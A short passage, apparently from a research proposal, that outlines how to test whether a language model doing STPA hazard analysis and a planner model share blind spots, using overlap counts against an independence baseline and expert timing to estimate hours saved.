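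Researchers could also measure the shared blind spot. They could take an unpublished STPA by experts, give the analyst model only the losses, hazards and control structure, and count how many of the experts' UCAs it finds. They could then test the planner in the same contexts. Suppose there are 100 contexts, the analyst model misses the danger in 20 of them, and the planner acts unsafely in 20. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, both would occur in about four contexts. An overlap of 15 would be strong evidence that the models share a blind spot. The researchers could also time the experts and the people reviewing the model's draft to find out how many hours the model saved.
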